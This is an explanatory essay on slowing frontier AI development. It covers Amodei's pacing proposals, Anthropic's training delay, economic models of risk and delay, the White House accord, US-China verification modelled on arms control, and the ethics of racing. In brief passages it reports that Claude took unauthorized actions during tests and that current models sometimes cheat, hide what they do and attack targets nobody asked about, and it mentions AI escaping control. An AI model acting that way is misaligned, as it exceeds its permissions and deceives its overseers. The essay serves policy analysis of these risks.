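He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so they would need help from governments.
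3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that AI was moving too fast. Martin thinks they talk about pacing AI rather than pausing it because they all believe someone will eventually invent the technology anyway. On that view, an indefinite pause isn't practical, but slowing down a little might give people time to build safeguards.

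Amodei opposes a halt for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, the benefits are so large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He now wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. One such limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

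### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic had already stopped some training in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

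In November Anthropic went further, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

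Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a six-week delay to Anthropic's training would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff could keep testing new ideas and working with their existing models in the meantime, then start the delayed training with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

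A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for the later stages anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake.

The table compares this delay with other measures. All the estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could improve itself, so they aren't independent. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply these periods to every new model from now on.

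| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | About 3.5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 126 days to superintelligence |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | About a year |

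The superintelligence estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A waiting period achieves fairly little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is easing off the accelerator when he should stop the car.

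The largest delay in the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that AI companies log what all their chips are doing, let auditors check the logs, and move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and customers. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research would have to cut this by about three-quarters.

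OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models that score better than a certain level until they understood them well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could cheat. A company could build an excellent model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity would make it look worse than it was.

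### What could people do with an extra year?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause work on powerful new models for six months, according to Gizmodo. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because nobody had a good answer for how they would use the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn very little from them about controlling systems that can. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

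This seems right about laboratory research but less so about everything else. Governments could have used 2023 to train inspectors, write laws and work out how to audit computing power. They would now be better able to slow AI down. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* asked for these same tools.

Researchers now have more to study, because current models sometimes cheat, hide what they are doing and attack targets nobody asked them to attack. They can examine when this happens and test whether a new training method prevents it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also give the public longer to decide how to use AI.

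In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. He chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In his model, waiting would make matters worse if safety researchers learned nothing, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems they understood no better.

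So the value of a year depends mainly on how fast safety research progresses, which experts disagree about. Larsen and Dean are less hopeful than Amodei. They think one year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place, such as an international agreement.

### The cost in growth and lives

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI by a year would lead to a great many deaths.

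The economist Charles Jones compared such benefits with the danger in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should choose the number of years, T, that maximises

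e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

Jones's model combines the chance of survival with how good life is for the survivors. The best outcome comes from using AI for 40 years and then stopping, by which time people are about 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. But the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra money once they are rich. If that value falls faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lets them live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money.

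In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the risk of catastrophe against the benefit of longer lives, considering only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and disease, they might have about 1,400. On those numbers, building it at once is better than never building it as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

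This is an argument against a permanent ban, but not against a short delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the only harm from waiting a year is that these people miss out on AI's benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 19.4%. Bostrom thinks it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. His conclusions would change if he counted future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay.

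Gan's model allows a similar calculation for economic benefits. He adds up the danger over time into a total, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), and he discounts the future by about 3% a year. The expected value of AI that takes T years to arrive is then proportional to

e^(−H) × e^(−0.03T).

An extra year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers H by more than 0.03. The table's second column applies this threshold to different levels of risk. The third also accounts for the lost lead, assuming that the delay raises the chance of China getting there first from zero to 10%, and that a Chinese win would halve the value of the outcome.

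| Risk without a delay | A year is worthwhile if the risk falls below | The same, with the cost of a lost lead |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% | Never worthwhile |
| 2% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% should oppose a year's delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts it at 20% should support the delay if it removes at least about an eighth of the danger, or about a third when the harm from losing the lead is counted. The figures for that harm are invented, but they show why people who agree about the benefits of AI can disagree about slowing down.

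Slower research also needn't mean people get less use out of AI in the meantime. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Doctors and businesses would wait longer for better models but could use the existing ones more. Investors might still lose money. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, and that spending on AI equipment could make up 2.5% of the American economy next year.

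### How much faster does competition make companies go?

Gan tries to estimate the gap between companies' actual speed and the speed that would be best for them as a group. His model covers the period from when AI can automate programming for AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the profits of all three, and the company that gets ahead is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

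Competing companies spend half of their computing power on capabilities research, get through this period in 18 months, and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three companies and maximized their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. They would then spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capabilities research, which is closer to a moratorium than to pacing.

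The difference comes from the companies' neglect of the danger to others and from the contest for the prize. Gan removes these causes one at a time:

| What drives the companies | Share of computing power for capabilities research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the prize | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Only the neglect of others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
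| Neither | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If the companies already count the full danger, removing the prize closes only 39% of that gap. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives its gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

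These numbers describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. He also leaves China out. A rule that adds 51 months to the period might be best for three companies with no foreign rivals, but 51 months is several times as long as any recent estimate of the American lead. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%. That drop is still far larger than the 0.8 percentage points needed to make a year's delay worthwhile at that level of risk.

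If only one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

Irving (2026) thinks a company could still do some good by pausing first (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*). It would stop its most advanced training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if the pause didn't lead others to stop. A company can start such a pause quickly because it only has to define the rules for its own staff. The main benefit would be political, since a leading company that gave up months of progress would be hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger. Gan's model can't be used to estimate this benefit because its companies respond only to each other's speed.

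### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September but accepted a need for some regulation, without giving details, Superville and Tang report. His allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). As late as 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position.

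Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the results

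The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though according to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law. It also sets no limit on speed, so Trump could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by speeding up. It could lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but in his model they offset part of that benefit by doing more capabilities research. If every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, and the companies would increase their capabilities research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

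Gan probably overestimates how much the companies would speed up. In his model, companies lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers, because he doesn't count the income from serving them. A real company that did this would soon run short of money. The model also can't show whether the auditors would catch a dangerous system before anyone used it, which is the accord's main purpose.

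### A gift to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the free models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would harm both efforts. China already leads in free models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants companies to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which they can't do with a model that anyone can download.

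Leavy is right that this requirement would be hard to meet for free models. But the requirement matters most for the most powerful models, and the United States could exempt weaker ones so that American models could still compete with Qwen in most markets.

The other, stronger part of the objection is that the American lead shrinks if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. This effect would weaken as China catches up.

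According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress to that end, including one on chip security. This is a good argument for a 60-day waiting period, which would cause a delay of a few months at most. It is much weaker for the extra year or two he hopes for, unless China agrees to slow down too and each side can check on the other.

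### Who should set the pace?

Some people who agree that AI is moving too fast don't want Amodei to decide how to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but points out that all his proposals would help Anthropic. The company already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. It was also ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a common speed limit tends to preserve companies' existing order. A newcomer might struggle to pay for audits that a large company can easily afford.

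Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, the good ones will apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, and the money comes from Anthropic's investors, they aren't independent. He expects something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

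Amodei answers some of this in his second essay. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every leading company and to let the government block dangerous models, including those used only internally. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and thinks companies that follow the regulations should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland also supports letting the government block models. He expects its decisions to be contentious because nobody can measure the risks well, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the dangers of their own products.

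Karpf's worry is more pressing now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. He wrote in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale, and it went ahead in November, less than two weeks before the company announced the training delay. The new shareholders can't see what happens inside Anthropic's laboratories any better than its rivals can, but they will notice if it falls behind.

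## Could each side check that the other had slowed?

Amodei's extra year or two for safety depends on China slowing down too, and neither government would take the other's word that it had slowed. An agreement would therefore need verification, which would reassure each side that the other was complying and make cheating less attractive.

If checking is so useful, rivals should sign arms control agreements all the time. They rarely do.

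### Why states keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn too much. A team that visits a military base to confirm that it has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that this fear can't fully explain the rarity, because a state can prove it is keeping its promise by letting the other side inspect.

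An agreement therefore needs monitoring good enough that neither side would gain by cheating. But the monitoring mustn't give the inspecting state such a military advantage that it would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman express the first test as a formula, here for a deal that one side monitors only by spying. In each period, a state that cheats completes its new weapons with probability λ. If it doesn't complete them, the other side detects the work with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discounting of the future, the state keeps its promise if

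[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, since everyone learns about the weapons once they exist. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, which is the most that one can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off the cheating side is if it succeeds than if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the secret work.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. Spies then need a 33% chance of detecting the work if G is 50, and a 56% chance if G is 70. If G is above 110, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheating side might finish before anyone can respond. These numbers are invented, but they explain why Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive within months, has so little faith in a treaty.

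Inspectors raise τ, but they can make the deal fail the second test. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that this problem is harder to avoid when forces are small. A state with 1,000 missiles can reveal where 50 of them are, but a state with ten might lose its whole deterrent by revealing the same amount of information.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. After the Gulf War, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were never sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement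 of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

This trade-off doesn't explain every refusal. In 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors, but Reagan refused to stop testing because he wanted the tests. Vaynman also argues in a later book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. York had hoped for something similar after Stalin's death.

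### How nuclear limits became checkable

The first Soviet-American agreement to limit long-range missiles, signed in 1972, mostly restricted launchers because satellites could count them. A missile could be hidden in a shed, but a silo took a long time to dig and could not be moved. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

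Inspections became possible when negotiators found ways to let inspectors check one fact without learning others. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile and ask to see its front end. The hosts put covers over the warheads first, so the inspector could count them without learning how they worked. Under an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate.

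CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the two governments extended New START for five years when it was due to expire in February 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Putin complained at the time that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them, the objection that Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts.

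Russia said it would stay within New START's limits anyway, and in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended. Trump preferred to negotiate a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Satellites can still count silos, but they can't see how many warheads are on each missile.

### What could inspectors check in AI?

AI is a harder case than missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation over technologies with both civilian and military uses is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is deeply embedded in a country's other activities, because inspectors then have to see a great deal to confirm compliance. Both are true of AI. The same chips can run a shopping assistant, design a weapon or train the next model.

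| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | Secrets it would expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Large sites and roughly how many chips they can power | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Almost none | In use now |
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | Chips missing from declared sites | Chips sold before tracking began, smuggled chips, secret factories | Factory output and the size of each side's stock | Manufacturers have sales records, but there is no international register |
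| Records of training runs | Forbidden runs on declared chips | Anything on undeclared chips | Training data and methods, and perhaps the model itself | Mostly designs and small trials |
| Resident inspectors | Secret internal models, automated research, false records | Projects at other sites | Nearly everything, unless their access is restricted | Possible within months at willing companies, but untried between rival states |

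Each side could use satellites to monitor the other's data centres, much as countries once counted each other's battleships. Epoch AI based its estimates for Horinger partly on satellite images, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better, but such images don't show what the chips are being used for.

Keeping track of chips would show whether a country had more computing power than it admitted. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 50,000 elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 59 chips, chosen at random by serial number, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. If the country has moved only 10,000, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. This is manageable, but it works only if the original list is complete, and smuggled Nvidia chips wouldn't be on it. To list Huawei's chips, China would have to let foreigners into the factories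 that American export controls are meant to hold back, where they would see how well production was coping.

Records could show what the declared chips were doing. In one scheme, a developer saves a copy of its model at regular intervals during training and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which reveals nothing about the model. The inspectors later pick two consecutive copies and rerun the training between them. If the result doesn't match, the record is false. To do this they need the real data and code, so they would have to work on computers that both sides guarded. It would be simpler to measure how much data the chips exchange, because pretraining connects thousands of them closely while answering customers needs only small groups. But newer training methods have models make huge numbers of separate attempts at a problem, which looks more like serving customers.

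Inspectors on site could learn things that instruments can't detect, by asking engineers what they were working on or hearing from one who was worried. They would also be the greatest danger to the company's secrets. If Aschenbrenner is right that the key ideas could be explained in a single call, covering equipment would not stop an inspector from remembering them. The United States would therefore risk its research lead by admitting Chinese experts to Anthropic or OpenAI. Both countries would also worry about sabotage, because an inspector who learned how a data centre is cooled would know how to shut it down.

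*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms and combines them into six layers, which use features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, or people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. If the six layers were independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But a secret data centre could escape every layer that starts from a list of declared sites, so the real figure might be much lower. Much of the equipment also doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a government determined to defeat it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists such tests among the work still to do, along with deciding how to respond to cheating.

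### Why better algorithms weaken the limits

Most proposals limit the computation used for training because it is measurable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining as a proxy for limits on danger. Restricting only systems that developers can't show to be safe would be better, but researchers don't yet know enough about AI safety to make such a rule precise.

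Computation becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. The table assumes that two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. It shows how much computation would later produce a model as capable as one trained at that limit, and how many H100 chips could complete the training in three months at 40% of their rated speed.

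| Years after the limit | Operations needed | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | 60 |

At first, a satellite could easily spot the building. After four years, the chips would fit in part of an ordinary office block. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to check thousands of universities and small companies.

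The draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier would cover most of the items in the table. It would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and restrict research on better algorithms. A ban on research is the hardest kind to check, because researchers may need little more than a whiteboard until they test an idea at scale.

The decline would probably be slower under a real agreement than the table shows, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. If limits on computation doubled the halving time to 16 months, the same model would still need about 4,000 chips after four years. But a limit on pretraining doesn't cover later stages of training or the extra computation that models such as o1 use when they answer a question, and both have become important ways to make AI more capable.

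### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent hoped to start work on protocols for the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control. But Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

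At the summit, the United States and China committed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both commitments from the two governments' statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement called it AI.

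The two governments didn't agree to slow down, limit computing power or admit inspectors. Berkowitz adds that it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough to justify using the channel. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

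Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cited a person involved in China's negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in the next round, in November. The account suggested that they define a "major risk", decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and set consequences for not reporting them (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue still involved no commitment to slow AI down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

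Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they and their officials described the result in three different ways:

- Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
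- The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention an agreement on either guardrails or military decisions.

None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue. A caption to an article by Abiri, published on 24 November in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next round as planned for that month. If officials held it, neither government seems to have announced a date or a result. The leaders discussed AI in November, as promised, but nothing published indicates that the detailed work on definitions and reporting has begun.

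Wider efforts haven't filled the gap. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

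### Which limits could the two countries check now?

Current methods are good enough to verify a limit on very large new data centres. Each country could count the other's from space, as it counts missile silos, without sending inspectors into laboratories. Agreeing on the numbers would be harder. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so Chinese leaders would see a simple freeze as another Baruch Plan. A common ceiling that let China catch up would be fairer, but American leaders would be harder to persuade.

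Checking a limit on the largest training runs would require chip registers and records that don't exist between rivals. With enough preparation, the two countries could probably make such a limit work for a few years. The checks wouldn't have to catch every small violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives spies time to find it and whistleblowers time to report it. After two years of better algorithms, the same site could train an equally capable model in about five weeks.

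Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect if the agreement is modest. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two competitors, pacing was worth 0.40 and cheating between 0.345 and 0.417, depending on how soon the rival noticed. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once there is a 24% chance that the rival notices at once rather than never. Imperfect monitoring is more likely to be enough for pacing than for a ban on superintelligence, because a state that secretly broke a ban might gain a decisive advantage. In that case, Coe and Vaynman's formula requires much better detection and may rule out a deal.

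For now, rivals can't verify some of each other's promises. A rival can't see from outside whether a company waited 60 days before using a new model in its own research, although embedded evaluators could check this for their own government. The promise that Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is at least as hard to verify. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and its owner could switch from one to the other with a software update.

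Governments could start preparing without agreeing to slow anything down. They could register new chips as they leave the factory, train inspectors, and let each other's experts try to cheat a test system at a data centre that holds no secrets. The register is the most urgent, because inspectors can't sample chips that nobody has listed.

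## Does "if we don't, they will" justify racing?

As long as neither country can check on the other, each can defend its own project by saying that the other will carry on regardless. Philosophers have argued about this excuse since the 1970s, beginning with the example of a scientist deciding whether to take a job.

### George and the keener chemist

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will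 go to someone without scruples who will push the research along faster.

A utilitarian judges an act by its effect on everyone's wellbeing, so they should tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this advice was wrong. The advice depends on what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then be responsible for the other chemist's more zealous work as well as his own. Williams also argued that nobody can think this way and keep their integrity, because they would have to drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's plans made that useful.

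The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse more sympathetically in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act is insignificant, and thought it very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. But he showed that a similar argument fails. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total.

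A country in a race is usually more like a bandit than like George, because it adds to the harm instead of just replacing someone else. George can keep the keener chemist out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, but if the United States builds a dangerous technology, China still has its own laboratories.

### When the premise is false

"They will" might mean that the rival will build the technology eventually, or that it will build it on the same schedule no matter what anyone else does. People often have evidence only for the first claim but treat it as proof of the second.

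Racing can speed up the rival. DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after OpenAI showed that one was possible, and Soviet physicists learned from the first American hydrogen bomb test. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, gives more examples from the arms race. Early research on missile defence led to missiles with several independently targeted warheads, which made both sides more afraid of a first strike. China built nuclear weapons out of fear of the superpowers, India partly out of fear of China, and Pakistan out of fear of India.

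Suppose a rival would need 12 years to build a technology by itself. If the leader races, it finishes in six years and the rival copies the technology two years later. "They will" is true in both cases because the rival gets the technology either way, but racing halves the time the world has to prepare for it.

The excuse is also easy to abuse. Glover considers the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, according to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). A government that wants a technology for its own reasons is a poor judge of what its rival will do, as the American Air Force was when it estimated the number of Soviet missiles.

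Still, the premise is sometimes true. Stalin would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did.

### Wrong even if it changes nothing

Many people think it can be wrong to take part in a race even if the rival will build the same thing at the same time. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos although the bomb project could manage without him. Another set of Pomona notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), criticises Glover for assuming that an act matters only if it makes a difference to others. Someone who cares about fairness thinks it is wrong to take an unfair advantage even when nobody is worse off.

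Glover himself wrote that refusing has a less direct effect too, because acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". One chemist's refusal might make it easier for the next one to refuse.

Williams's objection is harder to apply to governments. George bears many of the consequences of his refusal himself, though his family is affected too. A president who refused to defend the country would keep a clear conscience while millions of other people suffered the consequences. Integrity is therefore a better reason for an engineer to resign from a project than for a government to cancel it.

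Governments can't ignore the difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one. If an American AI escaped control and killed people in Brazil, the United States would have caused their deaths, whereas if a Chinese AI did so, the United States would at most have failed to stop it. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985) treats this distinction as essential to any morality based on duties rather than outcomes. The distinction gives a government a reason to accept a somewhat higher total risk rather than create the risk itself. That reason has limits, because the people in Brazil would presumably prefer whichever policy was less likely to kill them.

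### Small changes in a very large risk

Nobody knows for certain whether a rival will carry on after the other side stops. Even a 5% chance that it would stop too matters a lot when enough is at stake.

Lackey illustrates the reasoning with a sadistic dictator who offers a group of 100 people a choice. He will either draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw one of 100 numbers and execute everyone if it is 54. Each person has a 1% chance of dying either way, so from a selfish point of view the two options are about equally bad. By the same reasoning, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 8 million people for certain. A country that could lower the risk by that much would make an enormous difference, even if its rival would probably go ahead anyway.

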